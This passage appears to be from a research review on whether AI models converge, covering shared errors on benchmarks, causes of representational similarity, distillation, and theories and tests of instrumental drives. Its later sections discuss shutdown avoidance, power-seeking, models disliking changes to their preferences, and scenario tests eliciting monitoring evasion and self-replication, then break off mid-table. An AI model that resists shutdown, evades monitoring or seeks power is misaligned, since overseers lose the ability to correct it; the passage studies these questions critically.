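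In a larger comparison of 67 models on mathematics problems, every model failed the same 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times as many as Chen's calculation from pairwise correlations predicted. On a set of 79 science questions, there were none that all the models missed when they chose from a list of options, but there were ten when they had to write their own answers. A large group choosing from a list will usually include at least one model that guesses correctly, so multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all the models share.

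### The effect of preference optimisation

Begin and colleagues also tested whether preference tuning increases error correlation. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Comparing the same model before and after tuning isolates the effect of tuning better than comparing finished models from different companies.

For Tulu 3, an open family of models, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion weights and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Another model's correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but that model had scored only 54% beforehand on a test where guessing gives 50%, and guesses are uncorrelated. Further reinforcement learning on the smaller Tulu model added 0.03, which is within the margin of error.

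These are correlations between copies of one model. They show that preference optimisation makes a model repeat its own errors more consistently, much as lowering the temperature does. To test for convergence, researchers would have to measure the correlation between different models before and after preference optimisation.

### Adding question difficulty to the null model

All models tend to fail hard questions, so they agree more often than a null model based only on accuracy predicts. Suppose that half of a test is easy and half is hard, and that two models each get 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, with independent successes within each half. Both models have an accuracy of 60%, so the null model predicts matching results on 52% of questions. They actually match on 82% of the easy half and 58% of the hard half, or 70% overall. That gives an error consistency of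 0.375, which is due entirely to the difference in difficulty between the two halves.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with difficulty included. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model j gets item i right is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method could also account for a particular wrong option being tempting. They then measured whether models' successes and failures were still correlated after subtracting the predicted probabilities.

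When they assumed that all items were equally difficult, they found strong excess correlation, as the earlier studies had. When they let difficulty vary, most of the excess correlations shrank greatly, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

Goel and colleagues had played down difficulty because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But as the example shows, varying difficulty across a test inflates agreement even if models are no more similar on the hard questions. So their check doesn't rule out the explanation that Jo and colleagues tested.

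Difficulty can also produce errors in a common direction. In *Shared Item-Level Error*, all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover near two million. An estimator who is unsure of a quantity should move the estimate towards typical values, so some of this pattern could arise without shared data. However, this pattern explained only about 17% of the errors that each model repeated on the same question, and removing it left the correlation between different models at 0.60 to 0.69. A check for faulty answers flagged 5.5% of the questions, and removing those questions changed the models' average errors little.

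### How a uniform group hides its uniformity

Jo and colleagues inferred difficulty from the models' own results, counting a question as hard if many models in the group failed it. A blind spot that every model shares will therefore show up as a hard question rather than a shared failing.

Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by starting with only OpenAI's models, which probably share data and design. Their excess correlation was close to zero. When the researchers added other companies' models and estimated question difficulty again, the OpenAI models looked correlated with one another, because some of the questions that had seemed hard in general were hard mainly for OpenAI's models.

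A second experiment used simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of them were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests seemed unrelated when the experimenters analysed them alone, but their similarity emerged as the experimenters added 17 programs of other types and then 25 artificial ones that succeeded at random.

The weak excess correlation on HELM therefore has two possible explanations. The models may be independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may all be so alike that the method counts their shared errors as difficulty. Jo and colleagues could not determine which is correct.

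### Why a rich enough null model explains any agreement

Jo and colleagues proved that this problem has no purely statistical solution. They showed that for any pattern of successes and failures among m models, there is a null model that reproduces it exactly while treating the models as independent.

The proof assigns each question a hidden type that determines which models will get it right. For two models, there are four types: both succeed, only A succeeds, only B succeeds, and neither succeeds. Within a type, each model's probability of success is either 0 or 1. Results that are certain cannot be correlated, so the models count as independent given the type. We can then reproduce any pattern of agreement by choosing how common each type is. For m models, 2ᵐ types are always enough.

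Such a null model fits perfectly but explains nothing, because "questions that both models fail" only restates the agreement. A related theorem shows that, in less extreme cases, the remaining correlation between any two AI models shrinks to zero as a sequence of null models becomes flexible enough to fit the data as closely as desired. Jo and colleagues saw this on both leaderboards when they replaced the single ability score with as many as 64.

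### Choosing what the null model may explain

Researchers should decide, before looking at the result, which causes of agreement the null model may account for. Jo and colleagues recommend basing that choice on theory, including a varied set of models and questions, and repeating the analysis with several reasonable null models. If the conclusions differ, researchers should find out what the richer null model accounts for that the simpler one does not.

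When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability in their analysis of Hugging Face's leaderboard, the models divided into two clusters. The clusters matched the models' families and contributors more closely than different skills, such as mathematics and reading, so the second ability was absorbing the effects of common origin. Including both abilities in the null model would have been reasonable if the clusters had matched skills. Jo and colleagues concluded that these models share errors beyond what difficulty explains.

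To help decide between the optimisation and open-ended framings, the null model should correct for difficulty that any learner would face, but not for difficulty peculiar to current AI systems. Researchers could estimate the first kind from people's results on the same questions, or from models trained on separate data. A baseline that uses only accuracy cannot separate the two. The studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues used this kind of baseline, so they are weak evidence that models have anything in common beyond the test they took.

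Even a well-measured excess of shared errors would not favour the optimisation framing by much. Models would probably fail the same hard questions under either framing, and when they choose the same odd wrong answer, a common source is a more likely explanation than the demands of the task. The tendency of more accurate models to share more errors would be more informative if it persisted after correcting for question difficulty, but Jo and colleagues' reanalysis concerns the level of agreement, not that trend.

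## Separating the pull of the task from shared data, architecture and copying

A shared mistake can suggest that two models have a common source, but it does not show what that source is. Different companies' models share web text, the transformer architecture, gradient descent and similar post-training. To find out how much each contributes, researchers have to compare networks that differ in only one of them.

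### Shared examples and shared tasks

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small image classifiers, small language models, and small networks that compress and reconstruct images. They controlled how much the two networks in each pair had in common. Both networks had the same architecture, so differences in width or depth could not produce a trend in the similarity scores.

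One experiment tested the effect of data by varying the share of training examples that two networks had in common, from none to all. The similarity of their representations, measured by CKA, rose steadily with the overlap in nearly every setting. The exceptions were some of the image-compressing networks, which may have been too small to learn rich representations. The experiment isolates the effect of sharing particular examples, but not of drawing them from the same source. Even pairs with no examples in common learned from different parts of one collection, such as CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

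The effect of the task is harder to isolate, because networks that learn different tasks usually also see different data. Li and colleagues solved this by creating a set of images that they could label by shape, digit or colour. Both networks in a pair saw the same images, and only the labels differed.

| Task overlap | First network learned | Second network learned | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shape | Digit | 8 and 10 |
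| Partial | Two attributes | Two attributes, one of them shared | 80 or 100 each |
| Full | All three attributes | All three attributes | 800 each |

CKA rose with task overlap even though the images stayed the same, so the task has an effect of its own. But the tasks also became more detailed, from about ten classes to 800. A network that distinguishes 800 combinations has to keep more information about each image, and that alone might make two networks more alike. Adding pairs in which both networks learned only shapes would separate the effect of sharing a task from the effect of having a detailed one.

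Li and colleagues compared the causes using mutual information, which here measures how well a pair's similarity score predicts its overlap. It was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for the task and 0.747 when both increased together. These figures do not establish that the task matters more than the data, because the task figure comes from one architecture and one specially made collection, while the data figure is an average over several settings. Mutual information also measures how reliable a relationship is, not how large it is. If every step in task overlap raised CKA by 0.001 with no random variation, mutual information would be at its maximum even though the effect was negligible.

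Convergence may depend on how varied the training data is, as well as on how much of it the networks share. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many networks on standard physics problems from different random starting points. When the training data covered few physical systems, the networks learned different theories. With more systems, they tended to converge, although they sometimes still formed distinct groups. This fits Huh and colleagues' suggestion that fewer solutions remain as the demands on a network grow. But all the networks had the same basic design, which may have limited the theories they could converge on.

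### Matched comparisons of finished vision models

Experiments of this kind use small networks because training large ones repeatedly is expensive. Another approach is to find groups of existing models that differ in only one respect. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, did this with 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs of objects.

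The researchers broke each model's pattern of similarities between photographs into 50 dimensions. One dimension might give high values to animals, another to food or a particular texture. They then matched each dimension with its closest counterpart in every other model and averaged the agreement, after correcting for chance. The resulting universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Even the highest score was well below 0.84, the median agreement when they repeated the analysis on a single model from different random starting points.

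| Factor varied | Models compared | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 models of four types, all trained to classify ImageNet photographs | Not statistically significant |
| Task | 23 networks with the same architecture and images | Large |
| Amount of data | 12 models trained on a smaller or larger version of ImageNet | Not statistically significant |
| Source of data | 7 models of the same design, trained on different web collections | Less variation than in a random group of seven models |

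Mahner and colleagues concluded that no single factor accounts for universality. The evidence against an effect of architecture is fairly weak, since the 95% confidence interval includes the possibility that architecture explains up to 29% of the variation. The task had a clear effect. Networks that learned to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those that learned two-dimensional tasks, such as removing noise, had the least universal ones.

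However, all the networks in the task comparison scored low, with group averages between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set. Narrow training probably explains this. In a separate comparison, a model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while models of the same design trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. The content of the data therefore matters, even though large web collections seem to be about as good as one another, perhaps because they all contain pictures that people chose to put online.

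A model's universality had almost no relationship with its accuracy on ImageNet (a rank correlation of −0.04 across 101 models) or its size (0.08 across all 162). This does not necessarily contradict Huh and colleagues' finding that more capable vision models were more alike. They compared capable models with one another, while the universality score compares each model with all the others, including weak ones. Strong models could become more alike without becoming more similar to the whole set.

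### What untrained networks have in common

An untrained network has random weights, so any resemblance between two such networks must come from their design or from the inputs. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 trained language models with randomly initialised ones on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The untrained models were more alike. Their average CKA was 0.864, against 0.612 for the trained models, and they shared 59% of nearest neighbours, against 44%. Usama and Chang conclude that transformers start out similar and that training makes them less alike.

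Mahner and colleagues found that untrained networks scored close to zero for universality. This is compatible with Usama and Chang's result, though it looks like the opposite, because the two studies made different comparisons. Usama and Chang compared untrained models with one another, while the universality score compares a network with a set of almost entirely trained models. Untrained networks may share one arrangement of the inputs, and trained networks another. Training would then replace one kind of resemblance with another, and total resemblance could rise or fall.

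The arrangement that untrained language models share probably comes from the wording of the inputs. An untrained model assigns each word a random list of numbers, but it uses the same list every time the word appears. Two problems that share many words will therefore tend to have similar representations in any untrained model. The 800 problems came from four tests, each with its own style of question, which would strengthen the effect. Photographs of the same kind of object often have little in common pixel by pixel, so an untrained vision network has no similar way to arrive at the categories that trained networks share.

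The results also depend on the measure. For 800 items and 4,096 numbers per item, the earlier formula gives a chance level of about 0.84 for CKA, so 0.864 is not strong evidence that the untrained models were alike. The nearest-neighbour result is more convincing, since chance would produce less than 1%. The results also depend heavily on the layer. In trained models, CKA was 0 in the layer that first turns words into numbers, 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in deep ones. A comparison of middle layers alone might have found the trained models more alike.

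Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, found that the same untrained networks could score near the top on one measure and near zero on another. They rotated one model's representations to fit another's as closely as possible. Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the two models' representations of input i after this step. They then calculated two cosine similarities:

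- Direction between inputs: cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ), which is high if going from input i to input j means moving the same way in both models.
- Offset between models: cos(aᵢ − bᵢ, aⱼ − bⱼ), which is high if the gap between the two models is the same for both inputs.

The offset score was between 0.87 and 0.96 in all conditions and was also high for untrained networks. It is high whenever the two models' average representations differ, which can happen without any learning. The direction score was near zero for untrained networks, but among trained models it averaged 0.45 for pairs of vision models, 0.73 for pairs of language models and 0.31 for mixed pairs. This is good evidence that training creates a resemblance that architecture alone does not, but it doesn't show whether the task or the data is responsible.

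An untrained baseline is useful only if it uses the same measure, layers and inputs as the comparison between trained models. It should also include mixed pairs, in which one network is trained and the other is not. If a trained network resembles another trained network no more than it resembles an untrained copy of that other network, researchers have no evidence that training made the two alike.

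### Whether solving a problem makes models alike

Usama and Chang also tested more directly whether solving a problem forces models into the same representation. If it does, models should be most alike on the problems they solve. They were instead more alike on the problems most of them failed, with a CKA of 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. A similar pattern appeared in four models without instruction tuning, so post-training is unlikely to be the cause.

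Mathematics was the exception, with CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, whereas questions about science or common sense can be answered in more ways. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result. Each subject also had only 200 problems, and chance-level CKA rises as groups get smaller, so the contrast between subjects needs a calibrated test.

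The models were also more alike early in processing than later. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer from which they could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Much of the similarity between these models therefore seems to lie in how they encode a question rather than how they answer it. Shared language and architecture could explain similar encoding even if the models had not converged on a method of solving problems.

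### The search method

Almost all the networks in these studies learned by gradient descent, so their resemblance might reflect the search method. To test this, researchers need networks that behave identically but were found by a different kind of search. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case.

Their main example is a network that draws a skull. It takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the parents of the next generation from 15 variants. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks behind the chosen images, sometimes adding new neurons. Visitors had no shared target and could choose whatever looked interesting.

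Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and used gradient descent to train it to reproduce the skull. The two networks produced pictures that looked the same. Each neuron has a value for every pixel position, so the researchers could display its behaviour as a picture and compare how the networks built up the image.

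In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared early and later layers built on it. In the network trained by gradient descent, most neurons showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only in the final output. Changing certain single weights in the Picbreeder network altered a whole feature, for example by opening the mouth or closing one eye, whereas changing single weights in the other network distorted the skull.

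Kumar and colleagues call the second pattern a fractured entangled representation, because separate parts of the network handle what could be a single regularity, such as the symmetry of the two sides, and features that ought to vary independently interfere with each other. They attribute the difference largely to the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors in Picbreeder were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, so later changes built on that symmetry. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, with no pressure to find symmetry first.

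The case disproves the assumption that identical behaviour requires similar internal workings, but it is weaker evidence about why the workings differed. The Picbreeder network was guided by humans, grew from a simpler network and evolved by mutation, none of which was true of the other network. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without human guidance. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. However, a network's larger size is only weak evidence that it is fractured.

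Kumar and colleagues also respond to several objections. The disorder remained when they examined combinations of neurons, which might have looked orderly even though single neurons did not. It also remained when they changed many weights at once in random directions, and when they used a more standard type of neuron. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

A more serious objection is that drawing one picture is a tiny task. Huh and colleagues' argument from task generality predicts convergence when a network has to do many things, but a network can draw a single skull in many different ways. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might lead a network to represent symmetry only once, and they suggest this as an experiment. They also report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, and that GPT-4 no longer failed. More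 training may have unified the two kinds of counting, or it may have fixed the failures while leaving separate mechanisms in place, and we can't tell which from outputs alone.

The most useful follow-up for the dispute between the two framings would be to train many networks by gradient descent and many by open-ended search, then compare them all. If the gradient-descent networks resembled one another but not the open-ended ones, their convergence would be partly due to the search method, and so would be poor evidence about AI built by open-ended methods.

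### Post-training, synthetic data and distillation

Models from different companies can also become more alike after pretraining. In preference tuning, developers reward similar answers when they give raters similar instructions or use the same model as a grader. Begin and colleagues measured the effect of preference tuning only between copies of the same model. To test whether preference tuning makes different models converge, researchers could tune some pairs of models with the same graders and other pairs with different graders.

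Post-training can also make a model less like its own earlier version. Shang and colleagues trained a copy of the vision model CLIP further on ImageNet and compared it with the original. In the deep layers, the direction score fell from 1.0 to 0.72, but the position score, which compares the two models' representations of the same input, changed by less than 0.05. Whether the two versions appear to have diverged therefore depends on the score used.

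Synthetic data is model-generated text or other material used for training. Developers may create it deliberately or collect it by accident, because much of the web now contains AI-written text. Distillation is more direct because it trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. The student can copy the teacher's answers, its probabilities for possible answers or, if developers can access the teacher's internal workings, its representations.

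Shang and colleagues measured how distillation changes representations, using CLIP as the teacher and another vision model of the same size as the student. After ten passes through the training data, the scores in the deep layers had changed as follows:

| What the student copied | Position score | Direction score |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's representation of each image | 0.32 to 0.70 | 0.48 to 0.62 |
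| The teacher's pattern of similarities between images | Almost unchanged, at 0.32–0.35 | 0.48 to 0.74 |

The student's starting scores were close to the averages for separately trained vision models, 0.31 and 0.45, so copying raised similarity far above the usual level. But the student had access to the teacher's representations, whereas a company that distils a rival's commercial model normally sees only its outputs. The experiment therefore does not measure how much copying text alone would change a language model's representations.

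Distillation between companies has become a political dispute. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors.

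The dispute matters here because, in a comparison between a Chinese and an American model, one may have been trained on the other's outputs. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used the same phrase to advertise phone cases. The shared phrase could come from distillation, but both models could also have learned it from advertisements. The accusation of distillation does not settle which explanation is correct for any particular phrase.

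Release dates offer a partial test, because a model cannot copy from one that did not exist when it was trained. Researchers could compare an older model with two newer ones, one trained only on data from before the older model's release and one trained on later data as well. If copying matters, the model with later data should be more like the older one, once researchers allow for differences in capability. Shared oddities would be especially informative, as Sober and Steel's argument implies.

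### Why complete independence is out of reach

Small networks can learn from completely separate data, but today's large language models cannot be fully independent, because they need so much text that their developers rely on the same web. Li and colleagues note that versions of GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all learned from parts of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and that GPT, Llama and PaLM also used Wikipedia and collections of books. Training two models on separate halves of the web would not make their data independent, because pages quote, translate and summarise one another. Developers also read the same research, use similar architectures and aim for high scores on the same tests.

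Even if two developers could gather data separately, their collections would be alike because both would describe the same world. Two encyclopedias whose authors never met would both place Paris in France. Removing everything the two had in common would leave very little knowledge about the world. So a large overlap in content may mean one source copied the other, or that both are accurate.

Even separate collections of photographs reflect the same human habits. People photograph some things far more than others, usually place the main object near the centre, and divide the world into categories that suit their own purposes. Models trained on different collections could therefore converge on a human way of organising the world that a system with other sensors and needs would not share. Such convergence would support a claim about what training on human data produces, but not the broader claim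 that any capable system must reach the same representation.

Comparisons with animals help because monkeys were not trained on ImageNet or Common Crawl. Mahner and colleagues used each model's dimensions to predict recordings from part of the visual cortex in two macaques. Models with more universal dimensions predicted the recordings better (a correlation of 0.74 across models). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted better than the other half. Mahner and colleagues suggest that universal dimensions reflect the visual world rather than the design of a particular model.

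That is better evidence for a shared world than any comparison between two web-trained models. However, models with narrow training might do badly on both universality and brain prediction, which could account for part of the correlation. The test images also showed ordinary objects in categories that people had chosen. Training nine models to match human judgements of similarity made eight of them more universal, which supports a role for human categories as well.

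### A crossed design

To separate shared data from a shared world, experimenters need to control both. They could create two artificial worlds containing the same objects but with different relationships between them. In one world, for example, red berries might be poisonous and grow near water, and in the other they might be edible and grow on hills. For each world, two programs with different styles and interests would write separate collections of documents. Pairs of models would then fall into three groups:

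| Training documents | What the pair shares |
|---|---|
| The same collection | The documents and the world |
| Separate collections about one world | The world only |
| Collections about different worlds | Neither |

The difference in similarity between the first two groups estimates the effect of shared documents, and the difference between the last two estimates the effect of a shared world. The test items would have to be objects that exist in both worlds, so that every model could represent them.

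The experimenters would cross these four collections with two tasks, two architectures and two search methods, one of them open-ended. That makes 32 combinations. With three random starting points for each, there would be 96 models and 4,560 pairs. A simple analysis would fit the equation

s = b₀ + b_D·D + b_W·W + b_T·T + b_A·A + b_S·S + error

where s is the calibrated similarity of a pair. D, W, T, A and S are each 1 if the pair shares its documents, world, task, architecture or search method, and 0 otherwise. Each b estimates how much similarity the shared factor adds. The analysis would also need terms for combinations, because sharing a task might matter only for models that also share a world. Each model appears in 95 pairs, so the uncertainty would have to reflect 96 models and not 4,560 independent observations.

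To test for copying, the experimenters could also train student models on one model's outputs and check whether each student is closer to its teacher than to other models from the same combination. Untrained versions of every architecture would provide the baseline.

The most important pairs share a world and a task but have different documents, architectures and search methods. The training version of the optimisation framing predicts that these pairs will be clearly more alike than pairs that share nothing, and that the gap will grow in repeat studies with larger and better models. If similarity comes mainly from common causes, such as shared documents, architecture or search method, most of it should be absent from these pairs. The claim that open-ended runs diverge predicts that models from the open-ended search will grow less alike over time, even in the same world.

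Existing studies cover only parts of this design. Li and colleagues varied data and task but kept the architecture fixed, and Kumar and colleagues varied the search method on single images. The full design is feasible only with small models, and an artificial world simple enough to control may have fewer possible solutions than the real one. Fewer solutions would make convergence more likely, so it would be more informative if the models diverged than if they converged.

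## Testing whether agents share preferences and instrumental drives

The agent version of the optimisation framing predicts that capable goal-seeking systems will pursue some of the same means, such as continued operation and resources, even when their final goals differ. The main theoretical support is a theorem about ideal agents, but most evidence about trained systems comes from what language models write when given choices or imagined scenarios.

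### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Suppose an agent is at a fork. The left path leads to one outcome, and the right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose any of three others. Once the agent reaches an outcome, it stays there and collects the same reward at every step. If the four rewards are drawn at random from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. A far-sighted agent that always acts optimally will therefore go right three times in four. An agent with no foresight would compare only the next two states, the left outcome and the junction, and would go right half the time.

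*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this result. It models an environment as a Markov decision process: a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of where each action leads. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy specifies what the agent does in every state. The paper defines the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the best reward an agent could obtain from there. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a far-sighted agent has power of 0.5 at the left outcome and 0.75 at the junction.

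The theorem doesn't depend on drawing rewards at random. Take any four different rewards and list the 24 ways of assigning them to the four outcomes. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. In general, if a reward function makes the left path best, swapping the left outcome's reward with that of any of the three outcomes on the right makes the right path best. Each reward function that favours the left therefore corresponds to three that favour the right.

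Turner and colleagues treat being switched off as a state that the agent can never leave. If a far-sighted agent could reach 99 other lasting outcomes, being off would be best for only one in a hundred randomly drawn reward functions. In Pac-Man, their example, touching a ghost ends the game, but staying alive keeps thousands of lasting outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, although few of them resemble the game's usual score. The conclusion does not hold in every environment. Turner and colleagues describe one in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

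### From optimal policies to trained ones

"Most reward functions" refers to a share of possible goals, and developers don't pick goals at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that theorems about most reward functions describe tendencies across goals and establish nothing about any particular agent. It also leaves open whether trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

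A larger gap separates optimal policies from trained ones. An optimal policy earns the most reward by definition. Training only adjusts a network in directions that raised its reward on past tasks, so the result may be a collection of habits that never compares outcomes. Turner has since stressed this point in a 2023 note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal account of the theorem. Turner called the account "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training.

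Researchers have tried to close the gap in two ways. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality and showed that similar tendencies arise in any retargetable decision-maker, roughly one that can be redirected from one set of outcomes to another by changing its settings. The result covers many imperfect agents, but it still applies only to most settings, which may not include the ones that training produces.

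Krakovna and Kramar (2023) instead asked which goals an agent might have after training. Training can constrain an agent's reward function only in the situations the agent encountered. Suppose the agent enters a new situation in which it can shut down or move to several other states, each of which it could keep returning to. For every reward function that favours shutdown, swapping two rewards gives another that fits the training equally well and favours staying on. If all the reward functions that fit are equally likely, a far-sighted agent will probably avoid shutdown.

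In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that they are equally likely, because networks learn general features of situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, and a model that has learned to honour some shutdown requests may honour unfamiliar ones. The objection is convincing, but generalisation could also lead a model to resist shutdown, since a model that has learned to overcome every obstacle to a task might treat shutdown as another obstacle. Either way, the agent's behaviour would depend on its training, so the theorem gives no grounds for expecting differently trained agents to behave alike.

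### Which biases follow from rationality alone

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds less convergence than Bostrom did, even for ideal agents. Gallow first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would require too much sacrifice and probably fail. Bostrom's argument needs the claim that pursuit is rational, which depends on the sacrifices, risks and alternatives involved.

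Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we draw at random, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. In a single decision between two acts, neither is more likely to be preferred. Three biases appear in more complicated decisions:

- **Leaving less to chance.** The value of a gamble is an average over its possible outcomes, and averages vary less than single values. With three or more options, an act with a certain outcome is therefore more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst.
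- **Keeping present desires.** Suppose the agent can choose between outcomes a and b later, or change its desires now so that it will certainly choose a. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two possibilities, while changing them gives it only one. If all three possibilities have independent values from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three.
- **Keeping more choices for later.** An agent that can take today's prize or wait for one of many others will usually wait, for the same reason that the agent at the fork usually goes right.

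The last bias can lead an agent to risk its own survival, so it is not a drive for self-preservation. In Gallow's example, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Because roulette can lead to more choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play. In Turner and colleagues' examples, by contrast, staying alive keeps options open. Many real shutdown decisions probably resemble these examples, because a system that is off has no more choices to make. But an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible gains nothing from hoarding resources on the way.

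Gallow also stresses that a bias can make an act more likely than its alternatives without making it likely. The theory therefore predicts tendencies whose strength depends on the agent's goals and situation. It gives the most general support to the claim that agents tend to keep their present desires, and much less to the claim that they tend to acquire resources or technology.

### Preferences that become more coherent and more alike

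Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave pairs of outcomes to 18 open and 5 proprietary models and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated questions with the options reversed, since a model might favour whichever came first.

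From these choices, they estimated a utility for each outcome. In their statistical model, the utility of outcome x varies around an average μₓ with standard deviation σₓ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability. If x's average is one unit higher and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. Preferences count as coherent if one set of utilities can also predict choices that the researchers did not use to estimate it.

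These predictions were more accurate for larger models. Contradictory cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% for the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

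One test measured whether models value means for the sake of ends. In each of 20 scenarios, one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good result (for example, 70% rather than 20%). In larger models, the utilities of the starting points more closely fitted the value of the results. The pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so it seems to reflect what the models had learned about causes. The test shows that models can value something instrumentally, which an instrumental drive requires, but it doesn't show that different models value the same means.

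The similarity between pairs of models' utilities also rose with scale, and among models with similar scores on a general knowledge test, those with high scores differed less from one another. Part of this trend may come from measurement error, because random answers hide agreement. If the true correlation between two models' preferences is 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.4 when half the variation in each model's estimated utilities is noise, and about 0.72 when only a tenth is. Larger models answer more consistently, so they would look more alike even if their underlying preferences had not converged.

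Mazeika and colleagues suspect that pretraining on overlapping data causes the convergence. Similar preference tuning could have the same effect. The convergence is therefore about as likely if open-ended models of AI are right as if they are wrong (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

The results on power are more relevant to Bostrom's thesis. The researchers scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and correlated these scores with the models' utilities. For non-coercive power, the correlation was moderate and did not change with scale. Larger models tended to reject coercive power, though some capable ones still valued it. If a drive for power strengthened with capability, at least one of these correlations should have risen with scale. Safety training could have taught models to reject coercion, but it doesn't explain why the correlation for non-coercive power didn't rise.

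The models' attitude to changes in their own preferences fits the theory better. Mazeika and colleagues gave models descriptions of futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. The larger the model, the more it disliked reversals of its strongest preferences. This resembles the bias towards keeping present desires that Gallow describes, although the researchers note that it doesn't show models actively resisting such changes. There may also be a simpler explanation, since a model that strongly prefers peace to war might dislike any description of a future that favours war.

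A later test confirms that these preferences are consistent within one kind of question. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used the same method with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and asked about religions, animals, countries and policies. In all 28 combinations of model and subject, the estimated utilities correctly predicted at least 88.9% of the remaining choices, with an average of 94.4%. But the paper also describes a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. The agent version needs preferences that guide action, and a model can answer a questionnaire consistently without having such preferences.

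### How far a prompt can change instrumental behaviour

Unlike questionnaires about a model's values, scenario tests examine what it would do. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) used 76 scenarios designed to bring out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, evading monitoring and self-replication. Another model judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed such behaviour.

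Each scenario's prompt ended with one of two short additions. One encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and preserve its ability to act. The other required openness and obedience to human overrides, and explicitly forbade the behaviour the test measured. The models were versions of Qwen3, an open-weight family, with 4 billion or 30 billion parameters. The table shows how often their answers counted as instrumental behaviour.

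| Version of Qwen3 | Encouraging addition | Forbidding addition |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, pretrained only | 65.91% | 23.53% |
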